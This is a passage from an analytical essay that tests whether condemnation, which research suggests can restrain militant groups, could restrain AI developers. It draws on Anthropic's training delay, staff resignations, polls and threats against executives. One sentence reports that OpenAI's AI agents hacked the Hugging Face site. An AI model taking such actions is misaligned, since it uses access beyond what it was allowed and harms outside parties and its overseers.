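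Newer data do not settle the matter. *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* (Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2020) covers 760 groups, and *Live and Let Die* (Kahn, 2024) reports that 419 of them were still active in 2016. The recorded endings are victory or politics, force, splintering, merger and inactivity, so lost support again has no category. Some groups that lost support may be among the inactive ones, which stopped attacking for unknown reasons.

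All these datasets count endings, so they also miss any group that gave up a tactic because of condemnation and kept fighting.

### A clearly defined act

A militant can avoid condemnation only if he knows what would provoke it. The word "terrorism" is too vague for this, because even scholars of terrorism disagree about what it covers. Cronin's definition requires deliberate attacks on non-combatants. In the roundtable, the historian Richard English objected that this would exclude most of the deaths in the 1983 bombing of a military barracks in Beirut. He also asked whether a bomb that killed both soldiers and civilians would be terrorism for only some of its victims. A militia that bombs police stations could therefore promise to give up terrorism and claim that the promise didn't cover its attacks.

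Bans on particular weapons avoid this problem. Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has asked armed groups to pledge never to use anti-personnel mines, and more than fifty have signed. Both sides know what a mine is, and inspectors can look for one. But groups chose whether to sign, so many signers may have had little use for mines anyway.

A clear rule is not enough either. Islamic law traditionally reserves punishment by fire for God, yet Islamic State issued a ruling to justify burning a captured Jordanian pilot. *Deadly Clerics*, by the political scientist Richard Nielsen, cites this as an example of jihadists approving extreme violence that Islamic law normally forbids. The ruling also suggests that the group wanted a justification even for an act it was proud to film.

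### A need for justification

The most direct evidence that fighters care about religious rulings is a small survey that Nielsen cites. Mironova, Mrie and Whitt questioned 50 fighters in Syria from Jabhat al-Nusra, then al-Qaida's branch there, and 63% said that rulings by religious scholars affected their decision to fight. Many also recognised the names of two of the movement's theorists, Abu Musab al-Suri (84%) and Abu Muhammad al-Maqdisi (49%).

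With only 50 respondents, the margin of error on the 63% is about 13 percentage points. The fighters could choose several reasons, and members of a religious movement might give a religious one because it sounds respectable. They may also have decided to fight first and found the rulings later.

Nielsen describes two broader objections. One is that jihadists will say anything to justify what they do. The other is that poverty, dictatorship and large numbers of frustrated young men would have produced a rebellion anyway, perhaps in the name of communism or Arab nationalism. Nielsen admits that the second is very hard to prove or disprove, since nobody can rerun history without jihadism. But even if the second objection is right, ideas may still shape the form the violence takes, so critics might persuade a group to give up suicide bombing.

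Abrahms describes a debate over whether people join terrorist groups for political results or for the excitement and companionship of a close-knit group. He reads Cronin's evidence as mostly supporting the second view. A member who stays for his friends depends much less on doctrine, so he may drop a justification that outsiders have refuted and still keep fighting as long as his friends do.

The need for justification can also fade as a group changes. Abrahms says the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army in Colombia, came to emphasise "cocaine over communism". Once a group exists mainly to make money, its members may care little about attacks on its ideology. Delegitimization could speed up this change if it drives away the believers and leaves the criminals in charge.

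### Dependence on an audience

Groups that live among the people they claim to represent are the most exposed to those people's disapproval. Kahn, drawing on Cronin, gives the example of left-wing groups in Germany and Italy that used violence to hold themselves together and lost sympathisers who found it excessive. Nationalist groups tend to last longer, and the RAND report cites research attributing this to broader popular support.

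A group funded by a foreign state has to worry about keeping that state's support more than the local public's. The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front, a guerrilla movement in El Salvador, lost much of its outside assistance when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it made peace in 1992. Salvadoran opinion did not cause that loss. To put similar pressure on such a group, critics would have to persuade its patron, which may care more about hurting an enemy than about how the group behaves.

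Criminal income has a similar effect, since kidnappers and cocaine traffickers rarely need donations from people in the group's home region.

Lone attackers need no organisation and often very little money, but they are less isolated than the name suggests. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who carried out or planned such attacks in the United States and Europe. In 64% of cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something like this. Those who think the plan is wrong could talk him out of it or call the police. Public condemnation might make them more willing to do so, even though the attacker does not need their help.

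A terrorist group can survive being unpopular. *Reputation Building as a Strategy for Terror Group Survival* (2021) points out that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, is highly unpopular among the Muslims it claims to represent, yet has survived years of pursuit by the army and police. If killing routinely drove away the supporters that groups needed, deadlier groups should fall apart more often. Kahn tested this prediction and found little consistent support for it. But Kahn counted all deaths together, and a group's supporters may object to only some of them.

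A group can also look for approval elsewhere. In *A Quest for Legitimacy*, Aboud (2026) argues that local Islamist militants who lack legitimacy at home try to make up for it by joining al-Qaida's or Islamic State's network. If so, a successful delegitimization campaign in one country could push a group towards foreign sponsors who admire the conduct that people at home condemned.

The audience must also share the critics' standard. In an analysis for the Combating Terrorism Center, Scott Helfstein reports that across 190 countries between 1994 and 2006, terrorist groups were far more likely to exist where there had recently been civil conflict. He thinks people who regularly see violence become less opposed to it. That is plausible, but civil wars also leave behind weapons, grievances and trained fighters, any of which could explain the pattern.

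Audience support is probably the easiest of the five conditions to study, but Kinay Kiliç notes that researchers have rarely isolated its effect by systematically comparing similar groups.

### A messenger the audience trusts

*Deadly Clerics* is the most thorough study of why some Muslim clerics preach violence and others do not. Nielsen spent two years doing research among students training to be clerics in Cairo. He also listed about 11,000 Arabic-speaking clerics with an online presence and sampled 200 of them. This let him compare jihadist clerics with ordinary ones, whereas many earlier studies covered only jihadists.

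Nielsen statistically analyzed clerics' writings to score how strongly each cleric supported jihadism, then compared the scores with the clerics' education and careers. *The Lonely Jihadist* (Nielsen 2013), an earlier version of the study, used 27,142 rulings, articles and books by 101 clerics.

About 10% of the clerics writing online were jihadists, according to MIT News' *Why some Muslim clerics become jihadists*. Clerics with well-connected teachers and classmates were more likely to get academic posts and much less likely to become jihadists. Those who worked for state-run religious or educational institutions very rarely preached violence. Nielsen attributes this pattern to "blocked ambition", in which some men train for a scholarly career, fail to get a post or lose one, and then look for an audience elsewhere.

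This is a correlation, and Nielsen calls the evidence circumstantial. A student who already held radical views might make fewer useful friends and get fewer job offers as a result. To see whether the radical views or the career setbacks came first, Nielsen (2017, *Networks, Careers, and Jihadist Ideology*) examined the lives of 15 clerics who had turned to jihadism. He says only a minority fit the blocked-ambition story. The sample is also fairly small for this purpose, since 10% of 200 clerics is about 20 people.

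How clerics show that they are independent of the state is important for delegitimization. Nielsen argues that clerics with state careers reject jihadist ideas in exchange for the state's continued support. He argues that clerics without such careers have to attract lay followers, and preaching jihad helps them prove that the government has not co-opted them. Nielsen also found that jihadist-leaning rulings were popular online with Salafis, conservative Muslims who try to follow the practice of the earliest generations.

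This fits Kamolnick's warning that scholars would lose their authority if they seemed to serve the United States. The clerics a government can most easily recruit against militants are also those whose condemnation is least surprising. Dismissing radical preachers is also risky, because losing a post is one of the setbacks that Nielsen links to jihadism.

Experiments on government sponsorship are rare. In the one by Bélanger and colleagues, the two messages that clearly worked came from an imam and a defector. But each message had only about 90 readers, too few to show that the US government was a worse messenger. The experiment also didn't cover the more worrying case, in which people believe a cleric and later learn that a ministry paid him. A researcher could test that by playing everyone the same sermon and, a week later, telling a random half about the payment.

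Official sources are sometimes useful. In 2009 the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center published a count of al-Qaida's victims based on Arabic news reports. It found that 85% of those killed between 2004 and 2008 came from Muslim-majority countries. Helfstein says this prompted discussion on Islamist websites. Readers could check the sources themselves, so they didn't have to trust the American army.

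Helfstein also draws on psychological research suggesting that people persuaded by their trust in a speaker change their minds back more easily than people persuaded by an argument. A popular preacher may therefore get quick results that do not last.

### Choosing among competing scholars

Because Islam has no central authority to settle disagreements, a believer who dislikes one scholar's ruling can ask another, and the internet has made this much easier.

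Suppose a share s of scholars would approve an attack, and a militant consults n of them at random. The chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If the share of scholars who would approve (s) is 10%, roughly Nielsen's figure for jihadists among clerics online, a militant who consults seven scholars at random has a 52% chance of getting approval, and one who consults 22 has a 90% chance. If a government halved the share to 5%, he would need to consult about 14 scholars instead of seven for about the same 52% chance. Real militants do better because they go straight to a scholar known for saying yes.

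But a recruit may also care what his family thinks, and a ruling from an obscure website may not satisfy them.

Militants seem to care about a scholar's standing. Nielsen notes that Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaida preacher, claimed a master's degree he had never finished. Al-Maqdisi advertised on his website that an American study had named him the most influential living jihadist thinker. Critics might therefore do some good by exposing false credentials, which is much simpler than winning a legal argument.

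The lack of a hierarchy hurts militant leaders too. Helfstein notes that rival factions often declare one another unbelievers, and nobody has the authority to stop them. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, describes crises of authority, ideology and cohesion among jihadists (2026). Its main example is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a group with roots in al-Qaida that took power in Syria in December 2024. Clingendael attributes the group's ideological shift to weaker central authority and operational necessity, so practical needs may have mattered at least as much as any religious argument.

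### Condemnation that eases when the act stops

Some societies have accepted former militants. RENAMO, a Mozambican rebel movement notorious for killing villagers, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. This result may not show forgiveness, since many of its voters could have supported it all along or disliked the ruling party. In Italy, the state offered shorter sentences to terrorists who broke with their groups and gave information, and 389 had done so by 1989. Those prisoners responded to a clear offer of earlier release, not of a better reputation.

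Governments are often slow to withdraw their condemnation after a group gives up violence. The United States kept Gamaa Islamiyya on its list of foreign terrorist organisations until May 2022, more than 24 years after the group's last attack. Another group watching this would have had little reason to expect a reward for stopping.

Kahn's results suggest that the most violent groups have the greatest difficulty ending through victory or politics. Among groups that had killed few people, doubling the number killed raised the rate of such endings by about a third. The effect shrank as deaths increased and reversed at roughly 100, a figure calculated from Kahn's coefficients. Kahn attributes the reversal to governments not believing that very deadly groups will keep a promise of restraint. However, the reversal is only weakly significant, and it concerns what governments would concede, not whether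 a group's own supporters would forgive it.

### Costs to communities, clergy and dissent

Campaigns against extremist ideas reach many people who do not hold them. Nielsen estimates that about nine in ten clerics writing online are not jihadists. If officials demand that all Muslims condemn an attack, they imply that all Muslims share responsibility for it. That implication is unfair and supports al-Qaida's claim that the West is hostile to Islam. It may also make people less willing to report a relative they are worried about.

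Clerics who lose their followers' trust by joining a government campaign may not regain it when the campaign ends. The community then has fewer people able to settle disputes or criticise the next armed group.

Governments can also use the fight against extremism to silence peaceful critics. In September 2017 Saudi Arabia arrested Salman al-Oudah, the preacher who had rebuked bin Laden ten years earlier, reportedly after he welcomed a possible reconciliation with Qatar. Prosecutors later sought the death penalty. The arrest removed one of the few critics of al-Qaida whom the group's sympathisers had once admired.

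The most serious allegation comes from the historian John Schindler, who argues in the roundtable on Cronin's book that Algerian military intelligence had infiltrated the Armed Islamic Group so deeply in the 1990s that its agents orchestrated massacres of civilians to discredit the group. The claim is disputed, but if it is true, a government murdered its own citizens to delegitimize its enemy, and a standard example of militants destroying their own reputation is partly false.

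Governments reply that militants do far more harm to the same communities, as the count of al-Qaida's victims shows. They can also cite Helfstein's argument that while Western governments wait for moderate Muslims to speak up, extremists dominate the debate. And clerics who criticise militants may need the state's protection to stay alive.

These are good reasons to publish accurate information openly and protect people who speak out, but not to secretly pay clerics or imprison peaceful critics, which also makes the remaining messengers less credible. Some useful measures cost almost nothing. For example, Jones and Libicki advised the United States to stop speaking of a "war on terrorism" and to describe terrorists as criminals, because talk of war encouraged them to see themselves as holy warriors.

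### How strong is the support for each condition?

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence shows that each condition matters.

| Condition | Strength of support | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The act is clearly defined | Moderate for changing tactics, weak for ending violence | Armed groups have signed a ban on mines, but they chose to sign, and Islamic State justified breaking a clear rule |
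| The actor needs a justification | Moderate for recruits, weak for leaders | Most fighters in a small survey said rulings influenced them, but companionship or money may matter more |
| The actor depends on an audience that shares the standard | Moderate to strong | Groups with other sources of money or recruits can survive being hated, though comparisons of similar groups are rare |
| The audience trusts the messenger | Moderate | Nielsen found a strong link between clerics' careers and their preaching, but experiments on government sponsorship are few and small |
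| The condemnation eases if the act stops | Weak, though the theoretical case is strong | Former militants have returned to politics, but hardly anyone has measured whether they expected forgiveness when they stopped |

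## What would have to be true for this to restrain AI developers?

AI developers are mostly lawful businesses and researchers, and they do not kill people for a cause. Only one part of the reasoning about militants also applies to them. People who do something controversial usually have a justification for it and often need support from others who accept that justification. Critics who discredit it might therefore restrain them.

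No published work appears to have applied Wilner's theory to AI developers, so applying it to them here is an inference. Existing work on AI and deterrence addresses other questions. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) discusses how AI could change the way governments deter their adversaries. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Neither paper relies on attacking anyone's justification for acting.

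If the five conditions that seem to matter for militants also matter here, the prospects differ greatly from one developer to another.

### Which conduct could critics condemn?

Much criticism of AI companies is too general for them to know what to change. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of the company and its rival OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (post reproduced in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). A manager who agreed would still have to guess which decisions were wrong.

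"Recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI, is only slightly more specific. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the term covers everything from AI that helps filter training data to AI that builds its own successor without human involvement (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A company could renounce recursive self-improvement and continue nearly everything it does now.

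Releasing an open-weight model without first testing it for misuse is a better candidate. Outsiders can see when the weights are posted and whether the developer has published test results. Critics would still have to specify which tests are needed and which results should stop a release. Otherwise, a developer could run one easy test and go ahead. Critics would also have to object before the release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

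The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Conduct | Can critics define it precisely? | Can outsiders tell whether it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing open weights without misuse tests | Yes, if they name the tests | Mostly, if developers publish the results |
| Using a new model for AI research during an agreed waiting period | Fairly well, though companies could dispute what counts as new | Only with inspectors inside the company |
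| Training a model whose weights the company cannot protect from thieves | Partly, since security is a matter of degree | Rarely |
| "Racing to superintelligence" | No | No |

The acts that critics can define most clearly may not be the most dangerous. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will not be satisfied if a company tests its models more carefully but keeps trying to build superintelligence.

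### How developers justify their work

Leaders of the largest AI companies seem to think they need to justify their work, since they have repeatedly published justifications for it. Amodei released two long essays on the subject within eleven weeks. Someone who uploads a modified model under a pseudonym may not feel that need.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) justifies building AI mainly on the grounds that it will do enormous good: "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits". Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

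Critics can accept all of this and still favor a delay, because extinction would permanently end the benefits that a delay only postpones. Suppose a year's delay led to 10 million deaths that AI medicine would have prevented (an invented figure). With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Amodei probably thinks extra time would lower it by much more than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his view that another year or two "could greatly reduce the risk". So the two sides disagree less about the benefits than about whether one company can give the world any more time by stopping.

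This makes "others will do it anyway" the more important justification. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of it in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop building advanced AI, and their staff should quit, whatever rivals do. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that without one he wants the companies that care most about safety to still be competing.

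RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then a careful company makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone and giving up its lead.

But this leaves out the company's effect on its rivals. Suppose a careful company that stays in the race has a one in three chance of leading it. By staying, it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and hurrying lowers that chance by 7 points whoever leads, the world is no better off than if the company had never existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but nobody has a good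 estimate of how much.

Other critics object in principle. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Alexander's thoughtful case with a tweet by a technology entrepreneur who wants to win the race and dominate. Buterin thinks the two plans are effectively the same, because in both, people decide that they are the good guys and should therefore speed up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. This argument is strong for someone who thinks Anthropic is on that course. But Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, so he can accept Häggström's principle and deny that it applies to Anthropic.

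Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise that is harder to dismiss as naive. A company would stop its frontier training, move the researchers to safety and product work, and resume if its rivals did not follow. It would lose some time but could resume before losing the race. Irving also disputes Alexander's claim that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an outright one. Irving argues that a conditional pause requires companies to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do.

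The rivalry with China is a special case of the same argument. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland proposes that the United States pause soon, to show China that it is serious, and negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Supporters of Amodei's position can answer that a pause would use up part of a short lead on talks that may fail. Much depends on whether each country could verify that the other had slowed down.

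Developers of open-weight models appeal to openness, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's argument about keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Buterin describes the underlying instinct that something so important to prosperity should belong to all humanity and not to a small group in one country. Published weights also let outside researchers examine a model. Opponents reply that criminals can download the model too and train away its safeguards. Defenders of openness answer that criminals also misuse closed models, and that a few companies with a monopoly on powerful AI might be the greater danger. Which side is right may depend on the model, since a good translation model helps attackers much less than one that finds flaws in software.

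Simply warning that AI is dangerous does little to weaken most of these justifications. Amodei agrees that it is dangerous and concludes that careful people should build it first. According to paddo, Amodei said after Coxon's resignation that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while setting out how Anthropic would keep developing AI. Critics would do better to dispute the belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, because Amodei has written, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", though that is easy to say before anyone tests it.

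### Who could withdraw support?

A company needs staff, customers, investors and, less directly, voters. Each can hurt it in a different way, and they don't all object to the same things.

Staff are probably the most promising audience, because the best researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. If so, a company can change its conduct because it fears losing recruits, much as the theory predicts. But Amodei gives no figures, and his account favors the company he runs.

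Some employees have already left in protest. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on safety researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, and Coxon followed in September. A company can replace a few people, so departures would restrain it only if it feared that many more people would leave or refuse to join. Employers can also fire their critics. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.

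Customers seem less likely to have much effect. Amodei says they sometimes press companies in the same way recruits do. A bank may refuse to buy from a developer with a reputation for carelessness, but someone who wants a cheap and capable chatbot has little reason to ask how the company tested it.

Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic for slowing down. The company announced several safety measures on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, and it doesn't show that investors would sell if a company behaved recklessly.

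American voters are uneasy about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the polling centre AP-NORC conducted in late September 2026.

| Opinion | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Its pace is about right | 27% |
| It is developing too slowly | 8% |
| Neither party can be trusted to handle AI well | 39% |

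*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China, so one of the developers' main justifications is not especially popular.

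But people can think AI is moving too fast and still pay for a chatbot every month, so a company doesn't lose revenue just because of an opinion in a poll. The poll also followed a month of alarming news and has no earlier results for comparison, so it can't show whether the news changed people's minds.

Voters could withhold something more valuable by opposing data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major political races before the November 2026 midterm elections. If local voters refused to allow new ones, they would restrain developers by denying them land and electricity, and so computing power. But a refusal over electricity or water use would give no company a reason to test its models thoroughly, because people with those objections would object just as much to a data centre whose owner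 did.

### Who could judge developers?

No recognised body issues rulings on what AI developers may do, and a company that dislikes one expert's judgement can usually find another expert who disagrees.

Senior scientists have the clearest claim to authority. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is strong evidence that the worry extends beyond the companies. However, the researchers were judging a risk, and many might still think it acceptable to work at Anthropic.

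Company leaders are poor messengers even when they warn against their own industry. Alexander notes that people suspect them of wanting to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He thinks these suspicions are all clearly false, partly because several leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He may well be right, but a suspicious listener will still discount the warnings.

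Employees are more credible when they have something to lose. Coxon gave up a job, could explain what the work involved, and did not speak for a rival company. The resignation post got 169 million views, which paddo says is 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days after the resignation.

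Four days after the resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay its stock market listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The timing is consistent with the theory, but the companies were also under other pressures. OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked the software site Hugging Face (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*), and protesters had marched through San Francisco in July. In his essay, Amodei gives the speed of recent progress as a reason for slowing down.

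A larger group of employees had spoken in July through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have signed. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. They do not accuse their employers of wrongdoing. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which an employer could quote in its own defence.

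Religious leaders can reach people who have never heard of these researchers. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican offices published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, expressed concern that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI. Pope Leo XIV made a similar point in his January 2026 message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. These documents might influence Catholic voters and legislators. But few developers justify their work in Catholic terms, so a pope cannot use their own texts against them as a cleric can against a jihadist. Concern about concentrated power could even help developers who publish their models' weights.

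The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, tried to solve the problem by bringing together different messengers in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Vatican on AI. Almost any American could find someone on the list to trust. But a researcher at an AI company might care only about Hinton and Bengio, whose views they would already have known.

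### Do critics relent when a company changes course?

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 was a small test of this. The company said it had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Some critics gave Amodei partial credit. Lifland commended him for publishing his thoughts and called the essay a step in the right direction, but had several serious disagreements. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader thought the announcement "worth celebrating", while another asked whether it was "safety-washing", since the company might have been about to spend those weeks on other work anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without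 argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

Häggström became harsher after reading the new essay. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour and proposing to slow to 50. He then changed the 50 to 85. He would presumably relent if Anthropic stopped, so his condemnation does depend on conduct. But Anthropic has no intention of stopping, and he gives it almost no incentive to slow from 90 to 85.

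A company gains nothing from partial restraint if critics condemn everything short of a full stop, and it has no reason to take a large step if they praise every small one. Critics could announce in advance how they would respond to each step. For example, they might endorse a company that agreed to Irving's conditional pause but keep criticising one that only published an essay about pausing. But someone who thinks it is wrong to build superintelligence at all might find that endorsement dishonest.

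The signers of the October 2025 statement did set conditions for relenting. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions are clear for a government considering a ban, but no single company could meet them by behaving well.

### Why did Anthropic delay its training run?

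Anthropic's training delay is the best-documented case of a leading developer restraining itself. Amodei said the company had moved the training run from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

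The AI Futures Project's model puts the gain in safety much lower. Lifland reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic kept to it as AI research became automated, the model predicts that AI would become able to fully automate that research about two weeks later, and to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock, using the same group's model, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

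There are at least four possible explanations for the training delay:

- **Lost legitimacy.** The delay came within three months of Coxon's resignation, and Amodei plainly cares what recruits think. But no published document shows that Anthropic feared losing staff or customers if it went ahead.
- **Law.** No law required the delay. Anthropic may have wanted to influence the law, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing legislation, about a month before a new Congress was due to meet.
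- **Commerce.** Better security also keeps competitors from stealing the company's most valuable property.
- **Conviction.** Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, and the delay is consistent with what he has said for years.

Anthropic could have decided to delay out of conviction and commercial self-interest, without any outside pressure, so the delay is not good evidence that critics restrained a developer. Concern for its legitimacy may explain why it publicised the delay. Internal messages from October would settle much of the question of motive, particularly if managers had discussed resignations or the reaction they expected.

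### A company and an anonymous developer

The earlier model of a militant leader's choice also applies to a developer deciding whether to release an untested AI model. The developer holds back if the extra support it would lose by releasing is worth more than the release. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the release is worth 4 units to any developer after legal and other costs.

| Developer | Support at stake | Extra share it must expect to lose |
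|---|---|---|
| Large company | 30 | More than 13% |
| Small company that publishes its weights | 10 | More than 40% |
| Anonymous developer | 2 | Impossible, since losing everything costs only 2 |

A large company is easier to deter than most militant groups because it depends on many people who could leave. It can also lose more of its support before deterrence fails. Even if it had already lost four fifths of its support for other reasons, the remaining fifth would be worth 6, so the threat of losing it would still outweigh a gain of 4.

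But 13% is a lot, and it means departures, cancelled contracts or a lower share price. A critical headline may cause none of these. A company can also spend money on its reputation, so it may expect to lose less than its critics hope.

An anonymous developer has almost nothing to lose when critics condemn a pseudonym, because the developer can adopt a new one. Wilner, discussing the prerequisites for deterrence in a collection edited by Ouellet and colleagues, writes that it works best against a known adversary because anonymity makes threats harder to communicate and carry out.

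The companies that an anonymous developer relies on are easier to reach than the developer, because they have names, staff and customers. Few individuals can afford to train a powerful model from scratch, so most anonymous developers modify weights that a company has published, and many share the result on a website that another company runs. Critics could ask the website to remove dangerous models, and ask the company that published the weights to test how much harm a modified version could do. These steps would not stop people from sharing files privately.

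### If one developer stops, will another take over?

Restraining one company achieves less if a rival does the same thing a month later. The prospect of being overtaken also makes the company harder to restrain. Suppose the large company in the table expects to lose another 3 units by falling behind if it holds back. It will then hold back only if it expects to lose more than 7 units of support by going ahead, which raises the threshold from 13% to 23%. The small company's threshold rises from 40% to 70%.

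Substitution is an especially serious problem with open weights because a single release gives a dangerous model to everyone. If ten developers could each release such a model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 35%. By contrast, if critics persuaded nine out of ten militant groups to stop bombing markets, roughly nine tenths of the bombings might stop.

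The size of the leader's advantage matters most for the pace of research. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for six, it delays the frontier by about three months before a rival overtakes it. That rival may be one that critics have ignored. Condemnation works best on developers who care about it, so an effective campaign could leave frontier research to those who care least. This problem is close to Alexander's worry about unilateral stopping, and it arises with any pressure that falls mainly on the most responsive company.

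Critics can reduce the problem by condemning an act whoever commits it, and by putting at least as much effort into companies that don't write essays about safety. They could also use the pressure to obtain a law or an agreement that binds every developer. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* seem to have had this in mind, since they addressed the government. Most of the restraint would then come from the rule rather than from delegitimization itself, and the rule would bind developers in other countries only if their governments adopted it too.

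### Could condemnation encourage violence?

People have already threatened or attacked AI companies' staff. In April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". That month another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees.

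San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of the two companies. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) says that AI companies are spending millions of dollars to protect their executives.

There is no good evidence that any particular critic caused these incidents, and people threaten public figures for many reasons. Moral criticism could still lead someone to violence, because the strongest moral case against AI developers resembles a claim of self-defence. Al-Qaida told Muslims that they were under attack and that ordinary limits on fighting therefore did not apply. Someone who hears that a few named executives are about to kill every child on Earth might draw a similar conclusion, even if the speaker wanted only a law or a boycott.

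Critics who think AI could kill everyone can't be expected to keep quiet about it. But they can condemn decisions instead of people, tell listeners about lawful ways to act, and reject violence without making excuses for it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) is a fairly good model. Pace finds Alexander's defence of the more careful AI companies deeply distasteful, but writes that he has not forgotten Alexander's virtues and that the strongest argument should win rather than the loudest.

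Critics also have practical reasons to oppose violence. Killing an executive would not stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its rivals. Frightened companies would probably become more secretive, which would make it harder to see whether they tested their models. Researchers who might have resigned in protest could decide it was safer to say nothing. An attack would also turn the public against the critics, much as the Omagh bombing turned people against the Real IRA.
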